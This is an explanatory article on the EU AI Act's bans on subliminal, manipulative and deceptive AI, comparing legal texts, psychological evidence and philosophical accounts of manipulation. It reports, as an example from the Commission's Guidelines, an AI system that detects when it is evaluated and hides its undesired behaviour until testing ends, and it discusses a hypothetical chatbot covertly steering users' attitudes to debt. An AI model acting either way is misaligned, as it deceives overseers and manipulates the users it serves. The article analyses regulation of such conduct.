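# Legal bans on subliminal and manipulative influence, and whether they cover AI that changes people's values

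## The main bans and the terms they use

A small group of bans on manipulative influence mainly determines whether the law forbids a chatbot from gradually changing what a person cares about. Lawmakers wrote them to protect people's judgement from methods that bypass it, such as images too brief to notice, false claims or pressure on a known weakness. The broadest ban aimed at artificial intelligence is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Other EU laws partly overlap with these bans. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers against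 misleading and aggressive selling, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. None of these provisions mentions a person's values, so they apply to such a chatbot only if it meets their other terms.

### Beliefs, preferences, decisions and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly, such as that the 8.15 train is not running. A preference is a liking for one thing over another, and it may pass. After a month of an app's playlists, for example, a listener may like jazz better than pop in the evenings. A decision is a choice at a particular moment, such as pressing "subscribe" while a countdown runs on the screen. Values are the lasting principles by which a person judges what is good or worth doing. A father who has always put his children before his career has changed his values if, over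 a year, he comes to think that success at work matters more.

Influence on one of these often spreads to the others. A parent who learns how much sugar a cereal contains may stop buying it. This changes the parent's belief and decision without changing how much the parent cares about the children's health. When a person's values change, they can weigh the same facts differently, and this affects many decisions (about overtime, holidays or a move to another city), none of which need look odd on its own. Preferences are harder to separate from values. One sign of the difference is that people can disapprove of their own preferences because of their values, as when a smoker wishes not to want the next cigarette. The distinction is still unclear, because a preference that lasts for years and begins to shape a person's other judgements has become much like a value.

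Article 5(1)(a) names only behaviour and decisions as things the influence must affect. The Act's preamble uses the word "values", but to mean the public values of the Union, such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a)

The ban is a single long sentence, which lawyers take apart into conditions. By the count in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of analyses from a think tank on data protection, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list four of them and later add a causal link, which amounts to a fifth. All must hold together:

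1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques (influence through stimuli that the person does not consciously perceive), purposefully manipulative techniques (influence that exploits biases, emotions or vulnerabilities instead of giving reasons) or deceptive techniques (influence through false or misleading beliefs).
3. The techniques materially distort how a person or a group behaves, or have such a distortion as their objective. They do this by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that the person or group would not otherwise have taken.
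4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.
5. A plausible causal link runs from the techniques through the change in behaviour to the harm.

The ban covers only systems that meet all of these tests. It would not cover a shopping assistant that distorts a user's decision by lying about a discount if the lie costs the user only two euros, because the harm is trivial. It also would not cover a chatbot that gives frank and accurate advice about a risky investment, even if the user ends up much poorer, because the chatbot has used none of the listed techniques.

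A system that meets all the conditions is banned regardless of its benefits. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, calls this a presumption *juris et de jure*, which no evidence can rebut. The legislators decided that such practices currently have no acceptable use, rather than leaving companies or authorities to weigh the risks in each case.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, such as those of a child or a person with a disability, has fewer conditions. Article 5(1)(b) of the official text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. It does not mention an informed decision, or a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken.

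### Who must comply, and when

The Act puts the duty mainly on providers and deployers. A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the Union market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A Californian company that offers a companion app in France is a provider under the Act even if it has no office in Europe. A counselling service in Lyon that runs the company's chatbot for its clients is a deployer, but its individual employees are not. An organisation that builds a system and then uses it can be both.

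The client who talks to the chatbot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. Under the same exclusion, a man who privately uses a chatbot to wear down a former partner is not a deployer, so the ban does not bind him, although it still binds the provider.

"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Users don't have to pay, so a free chatbot counts. The channel doesn't matter either. The European Commission includes downloads, cloud services, physical products with AI inside them, and programming interfaces that let other companies' software use the system.

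"Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use in the Union, for the purpose the provider intended. The Commission reads this to include development and deployment within one organisation. The Future of Privacy Forum, in the opening post of its series, points out a difficulty with that reading, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. It is therefore unclear whether the Act covers a firm that builds a highly persuasive chatbot and tests it only in its own laboratory. The firm loses the exemption if it tests the chatbot under real-world conditions.

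The Act does not define "use". The Commission reads the word broadly, to cover any time after a system's launch and any misuse, foreseeable or not. The ban applies to deployers even if the provider's terms of service already rule out the forbidden use. This breadth matters for slow influence because a chatbot that was harmless at launch may become manipulative after an update, and the Commission expects providers and deployers to keep their systems compliant throughout. The Commission also applies the prohibitions to general-purpose systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and these include ordinary chatbots that were not designed for persuasion.

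The Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it could fail to cover a state's covert influence campaign. It also does little about exports. García Majado observes that the definition of "putting into service" could, on its own, cover supply to a deployer outside the Union, but that the Act's general rules on scope exclude this reading. In 2023, Parliament wanted to close this gap with a clause on EU-based providers that market Article 5 systems abroad, but the final Act doesn't include one.

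### How the wording changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained a much simpler ban. The European Parliament adopted amendments on 14 June 2023, and most of its wording is in the final Act. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the proposed ban and Parliament's amendments side by side.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
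| Link to the distortion | "In order to" distort | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Whose behaviour | A person's | A person's or a group's | A person's or a group's |
| Effect on decisions | No requirement | Impaired ability to decide, and a different decision | As Parliament |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm | Significant harm |
| Likelihood of harm | Likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |
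| Therapy with consent | No exception | Exception for subliminal techniques | No exception in the article |

The phrase "in order to" would have exempted a company whose system distorted behaviour as a by-product, for example of keeping users in conversation for as long as possible. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, both dropped it. By the end of 2022 the Council's draft said "the objective to or the effect of", but still limited the ban to subliminal techniques and to physical or psychological harm. The words "reasonably likely" also come from that draft. Parliament added manipulation and deception, influence on groups, and other kinds of harm, such as financial loss. It also put "purposefully" in front of "manipulative", which is hard to reconcile with a ban that covers effects as well as objectives.

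García Majado describes Article 5 as becoming more restrictive as it was drafted, and she is clearly right about the techniques it covers. The 2021 text would have missed her example of a chatbot that gets people to reveal their passwords, because the chatbot works in full view. But the amendment that closed this gap also narrowed the ban in other ways. The Commission's text had required only distorted behaviour and physical or psychological harm of any severity. Parliament added requirements that the person's ability to decide be impaired, that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that the harm be significant. Unlike the first text, the final one can cover a chatbot that changes what somebody cares about through months of flattery, without any hidden stimulus. But anyone invoking the ban against it must now point to a decision, not just a change in behaviour.

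Parliament did consider slow processes. Its accompanying recital, one of the numbered explanations in the preamble, included harms "that may be accumulated over time", and those words remain in Recital 29 of the final Act.

Parliament's proposed exception for therapy, a setting in which people knowingly ask someone to help change their outlook, was less successful. It would have exempted systems intended for approved therapeutic purposes from the ban on subliminal techniques, if the patient or a legal guardian had given specific informed consent. The exception covered only subliminal techniques, so it would not have exempted a treatment that worked by manipulating the patient's emotions.

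The negotiators left the exception out of the article. Instead, they wrote in *Recital 29* that the bans should not affect medical treatment that follows the applicable law and medical standards, which may require explicit consent, for example. This passage is wider than Parliament's exception because it covers manipulative and exploitative practices as well as subliminal ones. But it has less legal force, since a recital helps courts interpret an article and cannot override it. The maker of a therapeutic chatbot therefore cannot claim an exemption, and would have to argue that proper treatment is not the kind of harmful manipulation that the article prohibits.

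These changes had broad support. The European Parliament's summary of the 2023 vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gives 499 votes for the amendments as a whole, 28 against and 93 abstentions. In March 2024, Parliament approved the negotiated text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### Dates and the status of the Guidelines

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, well before most of the Act's other rules. The Commission published its Guidelines on 4 February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban, with heavy fines, since 2 August 2025.

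An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since expanded Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, with harmful manipulation and deception still first. The ninth concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that the additions apply from 2 December 2026 and that the 2025 Guidelines do not cover them.

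The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 5, but they are not binding. The Commission describes its examples as indicative, says each case must be assessed on its own facts, and promises to review the Guidelines as experience and technology develop. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A dispute would typically reach it through a national court. For example, a national court hearing a company's appeal against a fine could ask the Court of Justice what "materially distorting" means. In the meantime, authorities and companies have good reason to follow the Guidelines, since they are the most detailed official reading of the ban. But judges can depart from them if they find that the Commission has read the article too broadly or too narrowly.

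## Subliminal techniques

The AI Act does not define subliminal techniques, the first kind of influence that Article 5(1)(a) lists. In the older, narrow sense, they rely on a hidden stimulus, such as a word flashed on a screen for a few hundredths of a second. In a broader sense, a technique can be subliminal even if people see or read everything, as long as they don't notice that it is influencing them, or how. The difference matters a great deal for chatbots, because their users can read every word.

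### From a cinema to broadcasting law

In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have flashed the slogans "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during a film, too briefly for the audience to notice. He reported that popcorn sales rose by 57.7% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. According to EBSCO's *Subliminal Messaging*, Vicary later admitted that he had fabricated the results. By then the story had alarmed the public. It also affected legislation in several states, according to the psychologist Lynn Huestegge in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*.

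After complaints about a television advertisement for a game, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, issued a public notice on subliminal broadcasts in January 1974. It declared them contrary to the public interest "whether effective or not", because the people behind them intend to deceive. A broadcaster could therefore breach the policy with a message that influenced nobody. In the 1980s, John Kemp of the FCC's Mass Media Bureau told a congressional committee that scientists had considerable doubts about whether such techniques worked, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996).

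British law is wider. Section 319 of the Communications Act 2003 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to set standards that keep television and radio free of techniques that exploit the possibility of conveying a message to people, or of otherwise influencing their minds, "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred". The rule covers programmes as well as advertisements. Exploiting the possibility is enough to break it, without any harm or proof that anyone's mind changed. The words "fully aware" could even cover a message that viewers perceive without realising how it affects them.

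The European Union banned subliminal techniques in television advertising in 1989. The rule is now in Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). Article 9 doesn't define the term either, and it applies even if the technique has no effect and causes no harm. But it covers only commercial messages, so it would not apply to a political slogan hidden in a drama.

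The AI Act's ban is much harder to breach than any of these rules. A drinks company that flashes its logo in a television advertisement breaks the directive's rule by that act alone, whereas an AI system that does the same breaches Article 5(1)(a) only if it also distorts decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. One likely reason for the difference is that broadcasters lose almost nothing by giving up hidden images, so lawmakers could ban them without waiting for proof that they work. An equally strict ban on every influence that people fail to notice would affect much of advertising and software design.

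### Whether subliminal stimuli work

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) explains the narrow sense of "subliminal" using two thresholds from psychology. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect behaviour, and the subjective threshold when the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus passes the objective threshold but not the subjective one. Researchers test whether a flashed word is subliminal by asking people whether they saw it and comparing their behaviour with that of people who were not exposed to it. The result can differ between people, and even for the same person depending on how tired they are, so an image that most viewers miss may be plainly visible to a few.

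The best-known evidence in Vicary's favour came almost fifty years after his claim. In *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies* (2006), Karremans, Stroebe and Claus gave participants a visual detection task on a computer and flashed a subliminal text 25 times while they worked. One group received the brand name "Lipton Ice" and the other a meaningless string, "Npeic Tol". Everyone then made a virtual choice between Lipton Ice and Spa Rood, a common mineral water. The brand name made participants more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they made some participants thirsty with a salty sweet. If the result is right, the hidden word directed an existing desire for a drink towards one brand rather than creating that desire.

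Some later studies supported this finding. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which Thijs Verwijmeren and colleagues showed students a drink brand for 17 milliseconds. Warning thirsty students about subliminal messages beforehand protected them from the effect, even though the word still appeared too briefly for them to see. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* (2015) reports an online experiment in which participants exposed to the hidden brand name expressed a somewhat stronger wish to drink Red Bull (the correlation between exposure and wish was 0.19). The researchers could not control exactly how long each participant's screen showed the words, and they removed participants who reported seeing them.

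Huestegge tried to replicate the thirst effect in two experiments. In the first, with 230 participants, some of the results suggested that a hidden brand name might influence drink choices. The second, with 146, used only the condition in which the effect should have been strongest and made participants as thirsty as possible, but the brand name had no effect on their choices. The source is a conference abstract with few details, but the lack of an effect in the more focused test casts doubt on the original finding.

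Pooled results are also weak. Trappey combined 23 effect sizes from nine articles on subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found a correlation of 0.0585. For a brand that half of all people choose, this corresponds to about 53 people in 100 choosing it after a hidden message, compared with 47 without one. That difference could matter to a company with millions of customers, but only three of the 23 tests gave a statistically significant result in favour of subliminal advertising. Trappey left out Vicary's study because it lacked the necessary statistics, and the analysis predates the thirst experiments by ten years.

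A newer meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), pooled 351 studies of priming, in which researchers expose people to a word or image in passing and measure what they do next. The average effect was moderate, about 0.37 standard deviations, and held up after adjustment for publication bias. But that average combines hidden and visible stimuli, so it does not show how well hidden ones work on their own.

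A famous priming experiment shows why a hidden stimulus should be distinguished from a hidden influence. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues had participants unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and reported that the participants then walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), a blog post on AI negotiation agents, notes that a later team using a larger sample and automated timing failed to reproduce this. The participants had read the words, so the stimulus was visible even if any influence it had was hidden.

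Bermúdez and colleagues report wide agreement that subliminal stimuli have much weaker effects than popular discussion assumes. In the research they cite, the effects tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli tend to trigger only actions that the person already intends. This is hard to reconcile with the thirst experiments, where participants chose a drink after the task had ended, and is another reason to doubt those results. Even if they hold, a slight push towards one of two drinks is a much smaller effect than a change in what someone values. Replication Index argues that an AI agent has little need for hidden stimuli, because it can learn which arguments appeal to a person and then openly flatter them, create urgency or build trust.

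### The narrow and broad definitions

Bermúdez and colleagues set out two definitions. On the narrow one, a technique is subliminal only if the stimulus itself escapes the person's notice. On the broad one, which they prefer, the technique aims to influence behaviour in ways that leave the person likely to be unaware of at least one of three things:

1. the attempt to influence them,
2. how the influence works, or
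3. its effects on how they make decisions or form values and beliefs.

They argue from autonomy, which they understand as having one's own values and beliefs and being able to act on them. People who don't notice that something is changing their values cannot examine the change and decide whether to accept it or try to resist it. Even people who do notice may be unable to resist.

The Huawei-funded paper is a guide to ethical design rather than a test of legal compliance. It gives several examples of influence that the narrow definition does not cover. In one study, make-up advertisements matched to Facebook users' predicted personalities led to 50% more sales than untargeted ones, although other researchers have criticised the method. Uber told drivers who were about to stop work how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target, so that logging off felt like a loss. People could see these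 messages, but many would not have known why they received them or how they worked.

Bermúdez and colleagues also claim that the broad definition includes everything in the narrow one, but there seems to be an exception. Suppose a language app tells its users that it flashes vocabulary too quickly for them to see, explains why, and describes the likely effect on their learning. The technique is subliminal in the narrow sense because the stimulus is still hidden, but it falls outside the broad definition because the users know all three things on the broad list. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* classify the technique in a similar example as subliminal, but not as manipulative if it is transparent and users freely consent.

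Other scholars also worried about the narrow definition. Cohen (2023) found the concept of subliminal techniques inadequate for AI that detects and exploits weaknesses in how individuals make decisions. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) recommended the broad definition because a person can be aware of a stimulus and still be manipulated by it.

But the legal argument for the broad definition has weakened since Bermúdez and colleagues made it. They relied on a draft recital of November 2022 that mentioned imperceptible stimuli "or other subliminal techniques" that impair people's autonomy without their awareness. The word "other" implied that subliminal techniques included more than hidden stimuli. In the final Act, *Recital 29* has "or other manipulative or deceptive techniques" at the same point. It connects the word "subliminal" only with stimuli that people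 cannot perceive, and other unnoticed influence falls under the two categories that Parliament added. A judge could reasonably conclude that the narrow definition is right and that a broad one is no longer needed to fill the gap.

### What the Commission counts as subliminal

In its Guidelines, the Commission nevertheless chose a test very close to the broad definition. It considers a technique subliminal if the technique can influence a person's behaviour while they remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. This is one of the few places where the official reading of the ban mentions a person's values. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply.

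The Commission gives seven examples, none of which is illegal unless the other conditions of Article 5(1)(a) are also met:

- **Visual messages:** text or images that flash by too quickly during a video for viewers to register them.
- **Auditory messages:** words or sounds at low volume, or masked by other sounds.
- **Tactile stimuli:** slight physical sensations that affect a person's emotions or behaviour without their noticing.
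- **Subvisual and subaudible cues:** stimuli that human senses cannot detect at all under normal conditions.
- **Embedded images:** pictures hidden inside other pictures.
- **Misdirection:** drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another.
- **Temporal manipulation:** changing how users perceive time, so that they become impatient or dependent.

The last two examples do not need a hidden stimulus, so they count as subliminal only on a broad reading. For instance, a subscription page can use misdirection by surrounding its "free trial" button with animation and putting the renewal price in ordinary grey text below, even though everything on the page is visible. The subvisual and subaudible cues, by contrast, may be hidden so completely that they have no effect. A sound that the human ear cannot detect lies below the objective threshold, and there is no reason to expect it to influence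 the listener's behaviour.

Recital 29 mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality, which give a system more control over the stimuli that reach a person. The Commission adds "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware", and describes a game that players control with a headset that detects brain activity. An AI system could use the headset to train players' brains, without their knowledge, to reveal bank details or other intimate information. The Commission says it does not object to such headsets in general, if they are safe and respect privacy and autonomy.

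### Three cases

If an AI system inserts a picture of a casino into a video for a fiftieth of a second, and viewers do not consciously see it, the technique is clearly subliminal under both definitions. However, there is little evidence that the technique works, so the ban's other conditions are hard to meet.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about a recommender system that ranks videos in a way its users cannot see. Users can see each title, so the narrow definition does not apply. Under the broad definition, the ranking is probably subliminal, because users don't know how the order affects them. The evidence for this kind of influence is better than the evidence for flashed images. In an experiment that Bermúdez and colleagues describe, changing the order of the same 30 search results shifted voting preferences by more than 20%, and many participants did not notice. The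 Commission treats recommendations as persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. It is less clear how much a company must explain. Users who read that "we rank videos by what you are likely to watch" learn something about the system, but little about how a year of such videos may affect them.

The hardest case is a chatbot with a hidden aim. Suppose a lender funds a free budgeting assistant and instructs it to make users more comfortable with debt. The assistant never mentions the lender. It praises small indulgences and asks worried users whether saving has made them unhappy. This is not subliminal in the narrow sense, and neither is most influence through text, since people have to read words to be influenced by them. It is subliminal on the broad definition, because users do not realise that the assistant is trying to change their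 attitude to debt. They may also fail to notice that, after some months, they value thrift less.

However, a hidden aim doesn't always make a technique subliminal. If the assistant argued openly that people should borrow more, users would know it was trying to persuade them and could judge its arguments. They still wouldn't know who was paying for it, but the broad definition doesn't require people to know the influencer's identity or motives. Lawyers would do better to call this assistant deceptive than subliminal.

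The broad definition also risks covering ordinary advertising and design. Most people know that a perfume advertisement wants to sell them perfume, but few could explain how its music and lighting affect them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that many AI systems, such as those that manage energy use, do not affect human decisions, and that a technique must produce unawareness predictably, not just occasionally. Neither point excludes an online shop that uses AI to test thousands of headlines and keep the ones that sell best, and Bermúdez and colleagues accept that such testing can count as subliminal.

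Their stronger reply is that the Act bans subliminal techniques only when they materially distort behaviour and make harm likely, so an advertisement classed as subliminal will usually still be legal. But the law then relies almost entirely on those conditions to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and companies may have to assess many harmless designs to be sure that they comply. The Commission also wants the Article 5 bans interpreted narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. That is difficult to reconcile with its own test, under which many everyday advertisements would count as subliminal.

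## Manipulation, deception and lawful persuasion

Chatbots influence people mainly through words that users can read and understand, so most disputes over Article 5(1)(a) are likely to depend on whether those words manipulate or deceive. In 2023, during negotiations on the AI Act, Franklin and colleagues proposed definitions of manipulation and deception, and pointed out that the latest amendments mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining them. The legislators then adopted the Act without defining manipulative or deceptive techniques, which left the definitions to the Commission and the courts.

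Philosophers also disagree about what the many forms of manipulation have in common, and some deny that it can be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, constant nagging, threats to sulk, and making someone doubt their own judgement. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or threats.

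### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. A dating app would manipulate its users if it held back new matches until they were about to give up, because they would see the matches without suspecting that the app had timed them. This definition clearly separates manipulation from coercion, since a robber's threat works only if the victim knows about it.

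The best counterexamples are cases of manipulation that everyone involved can see. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels, even though Mike has hidden nothing from her. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the companies want her money, but still begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

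Defenders of the hidden-influence test can answer that people who see the pressure either cannot resist it, and so are coerced, or can resist it and are acting on bad reasons. But "coercion" is a strange word for an advertisement, and Zaire doesn't seem to be acting on a reason at all. Klenk also objects that the test makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. Under the test, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she sees through it, even though he behaves exactly as he would with a more trusting customer. A government that accepted the test might educate the public rather than regulate the companies.

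In *Defining Manipulation*, the first chapter of his book *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) instead describes manipulation as influence that does not respect "its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, he asked whether the influence "sufficiently" engages that capacity. Manipulators often trigger a quick, intuitive reaction that leaves little room for slower thought. For example, a health official might truthfully warn that skipping some precaution triples the risk of death from heart disease, when the risk rises only from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Sunstein counts this as manipulative, though he thinks it could be justified if it saved enough lives.

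Sunstein himself gives the best counterexample. A girl bursts into tears when her mother tells her she can't come to the school play. The girl doesn't appeal to careful deliberation, but if her tears are sincere, they show her mother how much the play matters, and she isn't manipulating anyone. A test based on deliberation works badly for good decisions that involve little of it. Sunstein also admits that his broader wording covers too much. Someone who talks to adults as if they were children fails to respect their capacity to choose, but isn't necessarily manipulating them. He offers eight versions of his definition and concludes that none captures every form of manipulation.

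*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) explains manipulation by the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce. On this account, a belief should be true, a desire should aim at something the person has reason to want, and fear should match the danger. Manipulators try to move people away from these ideals, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he makes Othello jealous even though his wife is faithful. The account allows honest emotional appeals. Sunstein reports that Noggle sees nothing manipulative in making people more afraid of a danger they have underestimated.

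Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, because the ideals that count are those the influencer accepts. Sincere zealots therefore don't count as manipulators. For example, if Mike believes that Janice ought to feel guilty, he isn't manipulating her on this account, however hard he presses. Under Barnhill's definition, people's beliefs, desires or emotions must actually fall short of the ideals, but the influence must also typically go against their interests. Sunstein replies that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up enjoying.

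On Klenk's own account, people act manipulatively if they want someone to do, think or feel something and choose a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons there may be for doing so. A father manipulates his toddler in this sense if he uses a silly song to get the child into a coat and chose the song only because it works, even though the cold is an excellent reason to wear a coat. Klenk does not use "manipulation" as a term of criticism, and he suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

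Klenk's account suits AI well, because software that tests thousands of messages and keeps the ones with the most clicks selects them without regard to reasons. The account is weaker when a persuader gives good reasons only because they work. Suppose a seller of solar panels shows a customer an accurate calculation of her savings, but would have used flattery if that sold more panels. He seems manipulative on Klenk's test, although the customer received only a sound argument.

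### The Commission's definitions

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence, alter or control people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence. In one of the Commission's examples, a system uses background sounds or images to make users anxious. In another, a system uses someone's personal data to write messages that are highly persuasive to that person. The Commission assumes significant harm in both examples, so they are of little help in deciding whether a technique is manipulative when the harm is small.

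This definition combines parts of the philosophical accounts. Its mention of biases is close to Sunstein's concern with quick, intuitive reactions. But the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it, which is hard to reconcile with Noggle's focus on the influencer's intentions.

The Commission interprets deceptive techniques as those that present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Its clearest example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. The Commission also includes a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. This example fits the definition awkwardly, because the system deceives its testers but may harm users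 who have no false beliefs about it.

Accurate statements can deceive too. Sunstein gives the example of a homeowner who truthfully tells a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs for ten years, when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. A similar principle applies in EU consumer law, which the Commission treats as a source of inspiration for the AI Act. The Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

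Chatbots also produce unintended falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The Commission says these may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has properly told users about the system's limits and built in safeguards. This does not apply to systems intended for or used in sensitive areas, such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. A general assistant that invents a museum's opening hours is therefore probably outside the ban, but a medical chatbot that invents a dose may fall within it even if users were warned about its limits.

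Article 50 of the Act separately requires deployers to label deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated or altered images, sound or video. It also requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are not talking to a human. The Commission says visible labels can reduce the risk of deception, and that the ban in Article 5(1)(a) may apply in particular where they are missing. But an unlabelled deepfake doesn't automatically break the ban. If a company posts a fake video of an actor praising its biscuits, the missing label may breach Article 50, but the video is unlikely to cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The Commission also accepts that some deepfakes and chatbots may distort people's behaviour despite the notice, so providing one doesn't guarantee compliance with the ban.

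*Recital 29* also covers techniques that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". This follows from the purpose of the ban, which the Future of Privacy Forum identifies as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. People can lose control of a decision even when they see exactly what is happening to them, as Zaire does. Without this extension, a company might escape the ban by disclosing its methods. Inability to resist is a high threshold, however. Many people find it hard to leave a flattering conversation, but few are unable to, and the Commission does not explain how much difficulty is enough.

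### The marks of lawful persuasion

The Act has no category of lawful persuasion, and Recital 29 uses the verb "persuade" for what manipulative techniques do. The term "lawful persuasion" comes from the European Commission. In its view, persuasion is transparent and respects autonomy: people are told what the AI system is for and how it works, get relevant and accurate information, and can judge for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

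The Commission also looks at who benefits. In its example, a company persuades customers if it analyses their emotions with their knowledge in order to serve them better, but manipulates them if it secretly detects their moods and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The Commission says only that manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator, and benefit is an unreliable guide on its own. A canvasser who asks wealthy people to vote for higher taxes on themselves may only be persuading them, and a woman who tricks her brother into giving up cigarettes has manipulated him for his own good.

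Consent matters because people can freely accept an attempt to influence them only if they know about it. Someone who signs up for a motivational coaching app has agreed to encouragement, but not to let the app exploit her fear of being alone. A system that complies with other laws, such as data protection law and its rules on transparency and valid consent, is also more likely to be persuading lawfully. Compliance is only supporting evidence, because a company can obtain data lawfully and then use it to exploit a weakness.

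Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, that comply with the law should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation. An AI system can therefore show hiking boots to people who like hiking, but calling something an advertisement does not excuse exploiting a vulnerability. How much protection people need from ordinary advertising is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics mostly object to advertisements that work by something other than information. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence to argue that these critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising.

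The Commission would allow even subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if they meet the conditions in the recital's passage on medical treatment. It also allows a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because significant harm is unlikely when any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the long-term benefits. The chatbot could still be manipulating its users on the hidden-influence account.

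### Four test cases

The scammer who clones a relative's voice is probably in the wrong on all four accounts. The accounts differ more on ordinary cases, where the answer often depends on the details. The table shows whether the influence is probably manipulative on each account, and whether the AI Act's ban would apply.

| Case | Hidden influence | Sunstein's test | Noggle's test | Klenk's test | AI Act ban |
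|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful emotional appeal | No | Probably not | No | Depends on why it was chosen | No |
| Accurate but one-sided evidence | If the slant is hard to detect | Yes | Yes, if the sender knows it misleads | Probably | If it misleads and causes serious harm |
| Flattery | If its purpose is hidden | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Only with serious harm |
| Message tailored to personality | If the tailoring is hidden | If it bypasses reflection | If it creates unfitting emotions | Usually | If it exploits a weakness and causes serious harm |

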